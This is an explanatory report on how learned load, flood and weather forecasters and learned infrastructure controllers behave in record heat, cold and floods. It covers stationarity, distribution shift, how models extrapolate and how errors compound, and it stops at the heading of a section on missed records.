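# Learned infrastructure controllers in a changing climate: how they behave in record heat, cold and flood

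## Weather history, learned controllers and distribution shift

Operators of power grids, reservoirs, drainage systems and buildings rely largely on forecasts to decide what to do next, and many of those forecasts now come from models fitted to past weather and demand. In December 2022, a winter storm pushed peak demand about 8% above PJM's forecast on the grid it runs across the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. In a statement published by S&P Global (2023), PJM said that an algorithm produces the forecast and that "the model had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23".

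PJM's model was a learned forecaster, meaning a model fitted to data that predicts weather, demand or river flow but takes no action itself. People and scheduling software acted on its forecasts. A learned controller chooses the actions, such as setting a thermostat, adjusting a gate or operating a switch on a power line. Engineers either fit such a controller to data or train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. Both kinds of model depend on the future resembling the past. A bad forecast affects the physical system only through the people or software that act on it, whereas a controller's bad output is already a choice of action. Most of the evidence from real heat waves, winter storms and floods concerns forecasters.

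### Stationarity and return periods

Hydrologists call the assumption that the past describes the future "stationarity". *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) defined it as the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". Under this assumption, a quantity such as the year's highest flood has the same probability distribution every year, which engineers can estimate from the instrument record.

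A flood with a return period of T years is one that the river has a 1/T chance of exceeding in any given year, so the 100-year flood has a 1% chance each year. The chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. This calculation is only valid if the annual chance stays at 1%. If it rises to 2%, the chance over 30 years becomes about 45%, and engineers may keep calling it the 100-year flood for a long time before they can detect the change in the flood record.

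Milly and colleagues argued that rainfall and river flow were already changing too much, and in too many places, for planners to keep assuming stationarity by default. At the time the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, most of it meant to last for decades. Water planners knew about climate change, as Milly and colleagues acknowledged, but were slow to change their methods because they found climate projections vague and not very credible. In May 2007 the US Senate rejected an amendment that would have required the Army Corps of Engineers to account for future climate in its projects.

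Besides inertia, the planners had a statistical reason for their reluctance. A drifting distribution has more unknowns than a fixed one, and engineers have to estimate them from the same short record or borrow them from climate models. The resulting design flood may be less biased but also less certain. Milly and colleagues called it crucial to find a replacement for the fixed distribution, but did not claim to have a finished one. Co-author Zbigniew Kundzewicz used milder wording than the paper's title in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management*, saying that the habit of reading the future from the past "has lost much of its value" for water managers. Power planners have been making a similar shift. *From Tail Risk to Design Baseline* (Patel, 2026) reported that system planners and grid operators now assume they will have to operate in extreme heat.

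Like a return period, a learned model relies on future weather resembling past weather, but the model's assumption is implicit rather than written down where an engineer can see it. Training adjusts the model until its average error over historical days is small. That error indicates how well the model will perform next summer only to the extent that next summer's days are like the historical ones.

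### Records and combinations

Rare events and record-breaking events pose different problems for such a model. A cold spell with a return period of 20 years will appear about twice in a 40-year archive, which gives the model a little to learn from. A record-breaking event exceeds anything previously observed at its location, so the archive contains no example of it. If years are independent and the distribution is fixed, such events become rarer as the record lengthens. Each of n + 1 years is equally likely to hold the highest value, so the chance that next year breaks an n-year record is 1/(n + 1), or about 1.4% after 70 years. A warming trend raises this chance for heat records. Developers often train load models on far less than 70 years of data, so even an event that is rare but not record-breaking can be missing from the training data.

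Single variables are only part of the difficulty. A model's training range, meaning the conditions that its training data represent, has to include combinations as well. Climate scientists study these under the heading of compound events, which Zscheischler and colleagues (2020), in *A typology of compound weather and climate events*, describe as combinations of climate drivers or hazards that contribute to risk for society or the environment. The definition builds on work that Jakob Zscheischler and others published in 2018. The typology has four types, and each has a recognisable counterpart in infrastructure:

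- Preconditioned events, in which an earlier state of the weather or climate makes a hazard worse. Heavy rain that falls on soaked ground runs straight into the reservoir.
- Multivariate events, in which several drivers or hazards lead to one impact. Heat raises demand for cooling while drought cuts the output of hydroelectric dams.
- Temporally compounding events, in which hazards follow one another. A second storm arrives before the dam operator has made room after the first.
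- Spatially compounding events, in which hazards strike several connected places. During a heat wave that covers half a continent, neighbouring grids have no spare power to sell.

The conditions that make up a compound extreme can be quite ordinary. PJM's statement mentioned the holiday and the weekend alongside the fall in temperature. A model will have plenty of holidays and weekends in its training data, but the data can't cover every combination of conditions. If a load model has five inputs and each is divided into ten bands, there are 100,000 possible combinations. Ten years of hourly data contain only 87,600 hours, most of which fall into the same familiar combinations. Many of the missing combinations are physically impossible, but the rest can occur, and the model has no data for them even where every input looks normal on its own.

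### Covariate shift and concept shift

In machine learning, a distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It has two main forms. For a load model, let x be the inputs (temperature, humidity, hour, day of the week) and y the load, the electricity demand on the grid at a given moment, in megawatts (MW). Training fits an estimate of p(y | x), the distribution of load given the inputs, to examples whose inputs follow some distribution p(x).

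In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a city whose hottest day in the training data reached 39 °C might now have a week at 43 °C, with the same houses, air conditioners and habits as before. The true relation between temperature and load has not changed, but the model had no data from which to learn it above 39 °C.

In concept shift, the relation between a model's inputs and the correct output changes. If half of a town replaces its gas furnaces with heat pumps, electricity demand on a −5 °C evening becomes much higher than it used to be, although the model's inputs are the same. Rooftop solar panels have the opposite effect on sunny afternoons, because houses that have them buy less from the grid.

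Data centres are the most current example. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, points out that a data centre's load follows its users' computing demand and is largely independent of weather and time of day, which load forecasters have always relied on. The effect on the grid is serious enough that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power systems, issued an alert in May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out essential actions for companies to address the risks from existing and new loads of this kind.

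An operator can see covariate shift coming when tomorrow's forecast is 43 °C, but can detect concept shift only afterwards, from the model's errors, because the inputs look normal. The remedies also conflict. Retraining on the last few weeks helps a model adapt to new heat pumps and data centres, but those weeks seldom include a record cold snap, while an archive long enough to include one goes back to when the town still heated with gas. Climate change can bring both kinds of shift at once, since households buy air conditioners after a bad summer and then use them in a hotter one.

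### From the weather forecast to the circuit breaker

The harm a wrong prediction does depends on where it enters the chain of decisions. On a power grid, that chain begins with the weather forecast. National weather services and private vendors forecast temperature, wind and cloud cover, mostly by simulating the physics of the atmosphere and increasingly with models trained on decades of past weather.

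Learned models have their longest record in load forecasting, which Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, calls the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations. Zheng reports that ISO New England, the grid operator for the six New England states, has used neural networks to forecast load up to seven days ahead for more than 20 years. The operator aims for an error of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. Grid operators generally judge such forecasts by their average percentage error. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for both the Texas and the federal regulator, told S&P Global that this is the wrong measure, because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". A model can meet an annual target for average error and still be far off on the few days when the grid is short of power.

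Power system operators use unit commitment software to decide which plants should run the next day, based on the day-ahead load forecast. The software looks for the cheapest set of plants that can meet the forecast load plus a reserve, given how long each plant takes to start and how long it must then stay on. The method is mathematical optimisation and involves no learning, but the load forecast is one of its main inputs. PJM forecast a load of 126,968 MW for 23 December 2022 and scheduled more than 155,750 MW of generating capacity, a nominal margin of roughly 23% (PJM, 2023). If the forecast is too high, the operator pays plants it does not need, but if it is too low, the schedule leaves out plants with long start-up times, and by the next afternoon it may be too late to call them.

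Learning has been tried in this step as well. From November 2025 to March 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US utilities, ran a competition for AI models that do unit commitment on scenarios built from Irish grid data. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), which presents the contest, argues for optimism on the grounds that many operating conditions on a grid recur, making the grid an ideal source of training data. This is the stationarity assumption again, and it describes most days fairly well.

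During the day, dispatch software also uses optimisation to adjust the output of running plants every few minutes to follow the actual load. The last stage is automatic protection, in which relays open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second when current, voltage or frequency crosses a threshold that engineers have calculated in advance. Some relays disconnect whole blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid from collapsing, which is called automatic load shedding. Learned models are therefore used mostly in the early stages, while the protection equipment follows fixed rules. A forecasting error affects customers indirectly, by causing too few plants to be started the day before.

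A reservoir has a similar chain. A rainfall forecast feeds a forecast of the river's inflow, the operator uses the inflow forecast to plan releases, and gates carry out the plan. Many dams also follow a rule curve, a fixed table of target water levels for each date that engineers derived from historical flows, so the assumption of stationarity can enter through both the forecaster and the table. Learned models fit most naturally at the inflow forecast. The final safeguard is the spillway, which on many dams simply lets water over once the level is high enough.

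A building's control system uses the weather forecast to estimate how much heating or cooling the building will need, then sets setpoints and start times. Simple control loops adjust valves and fans to hold those setpoints, with safety cut-outs as a backstop. A learned model can supply the estimate or choose the setpoints itself, as Google's controller for data-centre cooling did. Moving a learned model from forecasting to control is a smaller step in a building than on a grid. A poor setpoint in an office usually means an uncomfortable afternoon, and the owner can take the controller offline without asking anyone.

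### How much authority the models have

A learned model can have one of three levels of authority over equipment. It can inform a person who decides, feed its output into software that schedules plants or reserves, or act alone. Power grid operators commonly use models to inform people and rarely let them act alone. They have long fed load forecasts into scheduling software, but this is uncommon for most other model outputs.

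The most detailed inventory from a single operator is ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (August 2025). ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas and serves more than 27 million customers. The review describes two machine-learning tools in use. One forecasts how much charge the state's grid batteries hold, and the other forecasts the consumption of large sites that can cut their demand at short notice. Both average the results of several models, with an additional neural network for some extreme weather conditions, and show the forecasts to staff on an internal website. A third tool, still in development at the time, looks for faulty input data behind anomalies in market prices, which ERCOT's existing rule-based check had sometimes missed for more than six months.

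The two forecasting tools show that training data chosen to protect models against one kind of shift can leave them exposed to the other. ERCOT retrains the models at the start of every day on the previous 240 hours of data. This ten-day window suits batteries and flexible loads, whose numbers and operating patterns change quickly, so it guards against concept shift. But on the first day of a hard freeze after a mild fortnight, the models have been trained only on mild weather. Even in an ordinary week, the forecast for flexible loads had an average error of 6.6% overall and 16%, or about 450 MW, in the early evening.

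ERCOT's review lists uses closer to control only as possibilities. These include warning operators about weather patterns that tend to produce large forecast errors, setting the amount of reserve for stressed conditions, and speeding up the real-time calculation of secure power flows. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because engineers find it hard to see why a model gives the answer it does, data are scattered, and there are too few trained staff. The review's list of current uses understates ERCOT's dependence on such models because it leaves out the vendor software that produces ERCOT's load forecast, which influences the plant schedule more than either of the tools described.

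Tools at other grid organizations also leave the decisions to people. According to Zheng, ISO New England has a tool that uses the weather forecast to estimate the probability that each transmission line will fail, and alerts the control room. According to Stewart and colleagues, the California grid operator has been piloting an assistant that helps staff sort through outage reports, and EPRI has built one that answers plain-English questions about alarms and recently began to suggest basic actions.

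The Australian system operator AEMO has gone further and uses a model to set its reserves, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a brief on a meeting of six system operators from Australia, the United States and Europe. The model uses the weather, the time of day, the season and past data to estimate how uncertain the forecast is. The traditional rule, N-2, requires enough reserve to survive the loss of two major components, and the model's estimate overrides it when the estimated uncertainty is larger. On that description, N-2 sets a minimum, so a model that is overconfident in unusual weather can fail to add reserve but cannot reduce it below the N-2 level.

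Learned controllers that act alone are still mostly a research subject on the grid. Stewart and colleagues note that researchers have studied reinforcement learning for balancing generation, running batteries and switching lines, but that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation because a bad decision could push the grid past its physical limits. Their main exception is a system at Entergy Louisiana that analyses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure, then reroutes power or sends out a crew. The system switches local distribution lines, which is a much narrower task than balancing a region. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages, but that count does not separate extreme weather from ordinary days.

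News from late 2026 does not change the picture much. Utilities were using AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand, but *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found that inconsistent and unauditable outputs were holding back wider use. In October, PJM held its first summit on applying AI to a grid operator's work (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT was working with MIT on machine learning for connecting new projects to the grid, which is planning work. Exact numbers are hard to find. Utility Dive reported that New York's utility regulator had ordered companies to file a complete inventory of their AI uses.

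Errors can be large even when a learned system has little authority, particularly if many operators make the same one. In 2023 S&P Global reported that software from a single vendor, Itron, forecast about 65% of the peak load across nine North American grid operators. A flaw in that software, or a shared choice about how to treat extreme cold, could affect much of the continent on the same day. Operators fit their models to different loads and weather, so the figure probably overstates the danger in that respect. But it may leave out some of the danger, because operators that use other software can make similar errors. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains, listed GE, Enverus and its own systems as its forecasting tools and did not mention Itron. It too underestimated demand in the December 2022 storm, because it lacked historical data on such extreme wind chill.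 ERCOT said afterwards that it would seek another vendor for a backup forecast. A second vendor protects it against a software fault, but much less against a cold spell that is missing from every vendor's training data.

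## Why models fitted to past weather can fail beyond it

How much a gap in the training data matters depends on how often the weather falls outside the archive's range and what the model predicts when it does.

### How warming changes the chance of a record

In a stationary series of independent years, the chance that year n sets a record is 1/n, whatever the shape of the distribution. A century of such data should contain about five records, more than half of them in the first ten years.

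A warming trend adds to this chance. Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate*, calculated by how much, for temperatures that follow a normal distribution whose mean rises by v degrees a year while its standard deviation σ stays fixed. From the seventh year on, the chance is roughly

P(n) ≈ 1/n + 0.48 × (v/σ) × √ln(n²/8π)

The second term is proportional to v/σ, the yearly warming in units of ordinary variability. A v/σ of 0.01 raises the chance of a record in year 30 from 0.033 to 0.042. Wergen and Krug compared the formula with data from 187 European weather stations for 1976 to 2005. Daily maximum temperatures rose by 0.047 °C a year, with a standard deviation of 3.4 °C for any given date. In 2005 the average station set 17 heat records for the calendar date, and warming accounted for about five of them. The first term shrinks every year, but the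 second does not. After about σ/v years (roughly 70 at the European rate), the approximation is no longer accurate and the chance of a record levels off.

Warming has since sped up. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) found that all-time daily heat records on land were about 4.1 times as frequent in 2016–2024 as they would be in a stationary climate, and that one-day rainfall records were over 40% more frequent. Cold records occurred at only 20–50% of the stationary rate, depending on the dataset. This does not make learned models safer in winter, because a freeze can cause trouble without breaking a record, and as hard freezes become rarer, a model retrained on recent years has fewer of them to learn from.

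A shift in the mean has a much larger effect on rare events than on common ones. Suppose the hottest day of the year follows a normal distribution. The level it exceeds in one year out of 100 is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, that level is only 1.33 standard deviations above it, and the yearly chance of exceeding it rises to about 1 in 11. For a 1-in-1,000 level, the chance rises to about 1 in 55. Annual maxima are seldom exactly normal, however. At Europe's rate of warming, the mean temperature on a given date would take about 70 years to shift this far. Monthly averages and tropical temperatures would get there sooner because they vary less from year to year.

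Engineers also need to know how far new extremes are likely to exceed old records. *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (2021), a study led by Erich Fischer of ETH Zurich, used climate models to examine week-long heat extremes that beat the previous record by at least three standard deviations. Under high emissions, such events are two to seven times more probable in 2021–2050 than in the preceding three decades, and three to 21 times more probable in 2051–2080. In that later period, one would occur somewhere in the northern mid-latitudes every 6 to 37 years. Tandon (2021), in *Climate change will drive rise in ‘record-shattering’ heat extremes*, places the European heat wave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010 only in the two-standard-deviation class, and describes a typical pattern in which records barely move for several decades before one event far exceeds them.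 A model can therefore perform well for decades without being tested on the kind of event that matters most.

The probability of breaking a weather record by a wide margin depends on how fast the climate is warming rather than on how warm it already is. After a few decades at a stable higher temperature, the records would include the new climate's extremes, and large jumps beyond them would become unlikely again. Training data also lags behind a warming climate. If an operator trains a controller on the last 20 years of weather, the average training day is ten years old. At the European warming rate of 1976–2005, that day is about half a degree behind the present. This difference is small for an ordinary day, so most of the danger comes from the few days far beyond the old record.

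Daily rainfall totals have a heavy tail, meaning very large values are less rare than under a normal distribution. Fischer and colleagues note that the margins by which new rainfall records exceed old ones tend to grow even in a stationary climate. Flood models would therefore be exposed to large jumps in record rainfall even without warming, and warming adds to them.

### Reweighting the archive, and its limit

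Let f(x) be a model's prediction for inputs x, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the penalty when the true outcome is y, for example the squared difference. Training lowers the average penalty over the archive, which estimates

R_train(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with x drawn from p_train(x)

The operator needs the same average over the conditions in which the model will run:

R_use(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with x drawn from p_use(x)

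Covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs differs, has a standard correction called importance weighting. Each training case gets the weight w(x) = p_use(x)/p_train(x). Because w(x) × p_train(x) = p_use(x), the weighted average over the archive equals R_use, provided the archive covers every condition that can occur in use.

For example, suppose days above 38 °C make up 1% of the archive but will make up 4% of future days. Weighted training then gives each hot day a weight of 4 and every other day a weight of 0.97. If the model's error is 6% on hot days and 2% on the rest, its average error rises only from 2.04% on the archive to 2.16% on future days, but each hot day counts four times as much in training.

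Reweighting past data to match new conditions becomes unreliable as the shift grows. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the weights can become so uneven that the result depends on a few training cases, or even one. If the mean of a normally distributed input rises by one standard deviation, the effective sample size falls to about 37% of the original. If the mean rises by two standard deviations, it falls below 2%, so ten years of data are about as informative as ten weeks would be without the shift.

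Where the archive has no cases, p_train(x) is zero, and computing the weight would require dividing by zero. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, split the true error into a part from conditions the training data cover and a part from conditions they do not. The weighted training error equals only the first part, and because the second part is always positive, it understates the true error for every possible model. A model can therefore look well corrected for a hotter climate even though the estimate leaves out its errors on the hottest days.

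Fang and colleagues address this by adding a few labelled examples from the region the training data doesn't cover. In a toy problem with points in four squares, the training data covered only two. Ordinary reweighting worked for one arrangement of the squares but failed completely for another, while their method worked for both with one extra example per square. A grid operator, however, can't collect load data from a heat wave that hasn't happened. Data from a hotter city or a simulation might substitute, but only if people and buildings there respond to heat in the same way.

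Even in a fixed climate, a model can face weather beyond its training data, because any finite archive has a largest value and a later day can exceed it. For this reason, Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, define extrapolation relative to a model's training sample. They note that any method with a statistical guarantee beyond the data must make extra assumptions about how inputs and outcomes are related. Most models in use make such an assumption implicitly, through their mathematical form.

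### What common models predict outside their data

A regression tree sorts training cases into groups by thresholds, such as "below −5 °C", and predicts the average outcome within each group. If −5 °C is the lowest temperature threshold, the tree predicts the same load at −6 °C as at −16 °C when other inputs are equal. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that a forest's prediction is always a weighted average of outcomes in the training data, so it can never exceed the highest load in that data. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) avoids this limit by using trees to set the parameters of a conventional time-series model, which then makes the forecast.

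Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that outside the training data, the predictions of a very wide two-layer ReLU network quickly approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line also fitted the predictions almost perfectly, often from just beyond the edge of the data. These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

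The temperature-demand curve for ERCOT's grid shows how much the difference can matter. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, use a fitted curve with separate quadratic branches for cold and hot weather. Below 18.5 °C the load in MW is

D(T) = 47.2T² − 1,560.6T + 51,230

Two models could match this curve perfectly down to −5 °C and have no colder data. Below that temperature, a tree ensemble would stay flat, while a ReLU network might continue along the curve's slope at −5 °C.

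| Temperature | Fitted curve | Flat below −5 °C | Shortfall | Straight line below −5 °C | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 60,200 MW | 60,200 MW | 0 | 60,200 MW | 0 |
| −10 °C | 71,600 MW | 60,200 MW | 11,300 MW | 70,400 MW | 1,200 MW |
| −14.2 °C | 82,900 MW | 60,200 MW | 22,700 MW | 78,900 MW | 4,000 MW |

At −10 °C the flat model is off by about 11,300 MW, roughly the output of eleven large nuclear reactors, while the straight line is off by less than 2%. This example illustrates the mechanism and does not reconstruct any storm. The paper's dataset reaches −14.2 °C, so the cut-off at −5 °C is hypothetical. Real load models also use recent load as an input, which provides some early sign of unusual demand. The curve is least certain at the cold end, partly because meters record only the power that customers receive. If an operator sheds load during a freeze, the records understate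 demand.

Networks do not always extrapolate in a straight line. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input, which is the training average when the penalty is squared error. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that its built-in constants determine the output. A load model with a few weather inputs is probably closer to Xu and colleagues' setting, and one that uses whole weather maps may be closer to Kang's, but neither paper tested load models. The architecture of some recurrent networks for flood forecasting also puts a ceiling on their predictions.

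When an image classifier reverts to the average, its output indicates uncertainty, but the same behavior is dangerous for a grid because an average load forecast during a record freeze leaves too few plants running. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the default output is cautious. On this principle, a model that sets reserves could be designed to revert to a large reserve.

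Even within the training range, squared-error training pulls predictions towards the average. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces this to Bayes' rule. A model fitted to the archive learns p_train(y | x), the probability of outcome y given inputs x. This is proportional to p(x | y) × p_train(y), so the model gives less weight to an outcome that was rare in the archive, even when the inputs point to it. Suppose load varies around its normal level with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the inputs indicate the load with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.5 units. The best squared-error forecast is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the departure from normal that the inputs indicate. On days when the load turns out 3 units above normal, the forecast averages 2.4 units above normal.

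Such a forecast is right on average across all days with the same inputs, and the shortfall appears only when one picks out the extreme days afterwards. But under-forecasting those days harms an operator far more than over-forecasting ordinary ones, and squared error weights the two equally. Ren and colleagues correct for how often each outcome occurred in training. In their synthetic test, giving rare cases more weight helped, but left larger errors as the data became more skewed. Both approaches need at least a few rare cases in the training data.

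### New combinations of familiar conditions

A small example shows what a model lacks when its archive is missing a combination of familiar conditions. Suppose load follows

load = a + b·C + c·W + d·C·W

where C is 1 on a very cold day, W is 1 on a very windy day, and both are otherwise 0. If the archive contains cold calm days and mild windy days but no cold windy ones, the product C·W is zero throughout. The data then determine a, b and c but contain no information about d. A model with d = 0 and one with d = 5,000 MW fit the archive equally well and disagree by 5,000 MW on the first cold windy day.

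The form of the model determines d, the interaction between cold and wind, by default. A purely additive model sets d to zero. A tree that splits first on temperature may treat a new cold, windy day like any other cold day and ignore the wind. Wind increases heat loss from buildings, so d is probably positive, but an engineer has to learn that from physics because the archive doesn't show it.

Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from network theory. A ReLU network trained on a linear relation extrapolates it correctly if the training cases extend in every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant during training, or restricted several inputs to negative values, errors outside the training data became much larger. Weather archives almost inevitably have similar gaps because weather variables tend to move together. Checking each variable's minimum and maximum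 would miss these gaps, so detection methods generally measure distance from the training data across all inputs at once.

Climate change can also bring new extremes in two variables at once. Germany's 2018 growing season, for example, set records for both heat and dryness. Fischer and colleagues calculated that the chance of two variables breaking their records together by a wide margin depends largely on how strongly they are linked. Multiplying the separate return periods of heat and drought would therefore understate the risk where the two tend to occur together.

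### Error growth under a learned controller

The argument so far applies to both forecasters and controllers, since both are functions fitted to data. A controller has an additional problem because its actions change the situation in which it has to act next, whereas a load forecast that is 5% too low does not change tomorrow's weather. Suppose engineers train a controller on the past decisions of reservoir operators, and it releases slightly too little water before a storm. The next day the water is higher than the operators ever let it get at that time of year. The controller has no examples of such a high level in that season, so its next release may be even further off.

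Mistakes can add up quickly when one leads to others. Suppose a controller makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar conditions and, in the worst case, errs at every step after its first mistake. Over T steps it makes roughly εT²/2 mistakes on average, compared with εT if no mistake led to another. With hourly decisions for a week and ε = 0.1%, that is about 13 mistakes instead of 0.17. Real controllers often recover, so this is an upper bound rather than a forecast. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same process in robots that learn by copying experts.

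For quantities such as temperature or water level, the size of the deviation matters more than the number of mistakes. Say that each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor k and adds a new error δ:

- With k = 0.8, as in a building that drifts back towards its normal temperature, the deviation levels off at 5δ.
- With k = 1, as in a reservoir where wrongly stored water stays until someone releases it, the deviation reaches 24δ after 24 steps.
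- With k = 1.1, it reaches about 88δ after 24 steps and keeps accelerating.

The factor k depends on the physical system and on how the controller responds once it is off course. Records of skilled operators contain few examples of such responses, because skilled operators are seldom far off course. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some smooth systems the error of a controller that copies an expert grows exponentially with time, even though the system and the expert are both stable. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out such growth. These are worst-case results and do not establish how common such systems are among dams or cooling plants.

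The best-known remedy is DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Engineers let the learned controller run, ask an expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, add those examples to the training data and retrain. Under certain assumptions, the resulting controller performs well in the situations its own actions lead to. Collecting these examples with a partly trained controller on a real dam would be too dangerous, so in practice engineers use a simulator.

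Reinforcement learning in a simulator has a similar advantage, because the controller experiences the consequences of its own mistakes during training. This helps only with the weather and physics that the simulator includes. If the simulator is itself fitted to operating data, it can also fail in conditions outside those data. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) found that a system model with low training error can still produce poor control, because the resulting controller may enter states that the data do not represent.

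### When physical structure helps

Models can extrapolate successfully if their structure fits the problem, but extra flexibility can undo this benefit. Xu and colleagues trained networks whose units compute squares to learn a quadratic function. Two-layer networks remained accurate well outside the training data, but four-layer networks did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers that the true function does not contain.

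In the ERCOT example, a model that assumes a quadratic would recover the 71,600 MW at −10 °C from warmer data alone. This works only if the relation keeps the same form beyond the data, the parameters can be estimated accurately from the archive, and no new process sets in. Small errors in the parameters grow with distance from the data. If the level and slope at −5 °C are right but the coefficient of T² is off by 10, the forecast is off by 250 MW at −10 °C and by 1,000 MW at −15 °C. The last condition is doubtful for electricity demand. Many heat pumps switch on electric resistance heaters in severe cold, which steepens the curve. Once every heater in a house is running at full power, its heating demand can't rise any further, which flattens the curve.

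Conservation laws are a safer basis for models than fitted curves because they hold in any weather. Even in a record flood, water that flows into a reservoir must either leave it or stay there. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports that physics-based weather models did better than AI models in tests on record-breaking events. Their reliance on conservation laws probably helps explain this. But simulators of rivers and buildings also contain empirical parts, such as friction coefficients and assumptions about people's habits, which engineers calibrate on past data.

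The term "physics-informed" can cover statistical patterns as well as physical laws. Abubakkar and colleagues use it for a training penalty on forecasts that stray too far from the fitted ERCOT curve, which is a statistical summary of past demand. The penalty applies only to training hours, so it does not directly constrain the network at temperatures absent from the training data. A second penalty discourages forecasts of hourly changes above about 4,800 MW, a limit that only 0.5% of training hours exceeded. This suppresses implausible jumps on ordinary days, but it could also suppress a correct forecast of a large change on an unprecedented day.

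Buriticá and Engelke's method needs no physical law. It first rescales inputs and outcomes to a common distribution, then assumes that the relation between them becomes nearly linear at the edge of the data. This assumption holds for a broad class of models, and the method can extend a random forest's predictions where they would otherwise stay flat. With several inputs, however, their version assumes that the effects add up, so it does not account for wind and cold reinforcing each other on a cold, windy day.

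Data from inside the training range cannot show which of these assumptions is right, because a flat line, a straight line and a curve may all fit the data equally well. A modeller can test an assumption by withholding the most extreme days, fitting the model to the rest and checking how well it predicts the withheld days. Good predictions show that the assumption holds as far as those days reach, but the next record may be well beyond them.

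## Tests of AI weather models on record-breaking events

Researchers have tested AI weather models on record-breaking events more thoroughly than any other learned forecasters. Developers train such a model on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model. Most use ERA5, a global reanalysis on a grid of about 28 km from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI model, a neural network, learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, usually six, from its current state. It makes a ten-day forecast by repeatedly taking its own output as input. A physics-based model also moves forward in steps, but it solves equations of motion, heat and moisture that hold equally for weather nobody has observed. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that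 AI models still rely on physics-based ones for their training data and generally for their starting conditions.

An error in either kind of forecast carries over to any system that uses it. On the fitted ERCOT curve from the previous section, a forecast of −7 °C for an hour that turns out to be −10 °C lowers the predicted load by about 7,100 MW, even if the load model is perfect. A building controller that preheats based on the same forecast would start too late. The tests below evaluated only the forecasts, not what controllers did with them.

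### Records in heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of deterministic models, which give a single forecast rather than a range. Their paper, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, is the journal version of the comparison mentioned in the previous section. They defined records against ERA5 data for 1979–2017, the period used to train nearly all the models. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land grid cells outside Antarctica. Any value beyond these in a test year counted as a record, so an unusually mild January day could be a heat record. They did not update the records during the test year, because a model does not learn from new events unless it is retrained.

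The 2020 data contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because a single heat wave breaks records in many neighbouring grid cells and at several times.

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast (from Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (Fudan University) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, the three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors at most of them. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time up to ten days. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018, and in versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for real-time use.

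The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. At a lead time of two days, they forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and this bias increased with the margin. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data. For cold records, HRES's error barely changed with the margin, and it underestimated large heat and wind records only mildly.

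The AI models predicted too few records overall and tended to miss the same ones. A second AI weather forecast may therefore be as weak a backup as a second load-forecasting vendor.

### Missed records and false alarms

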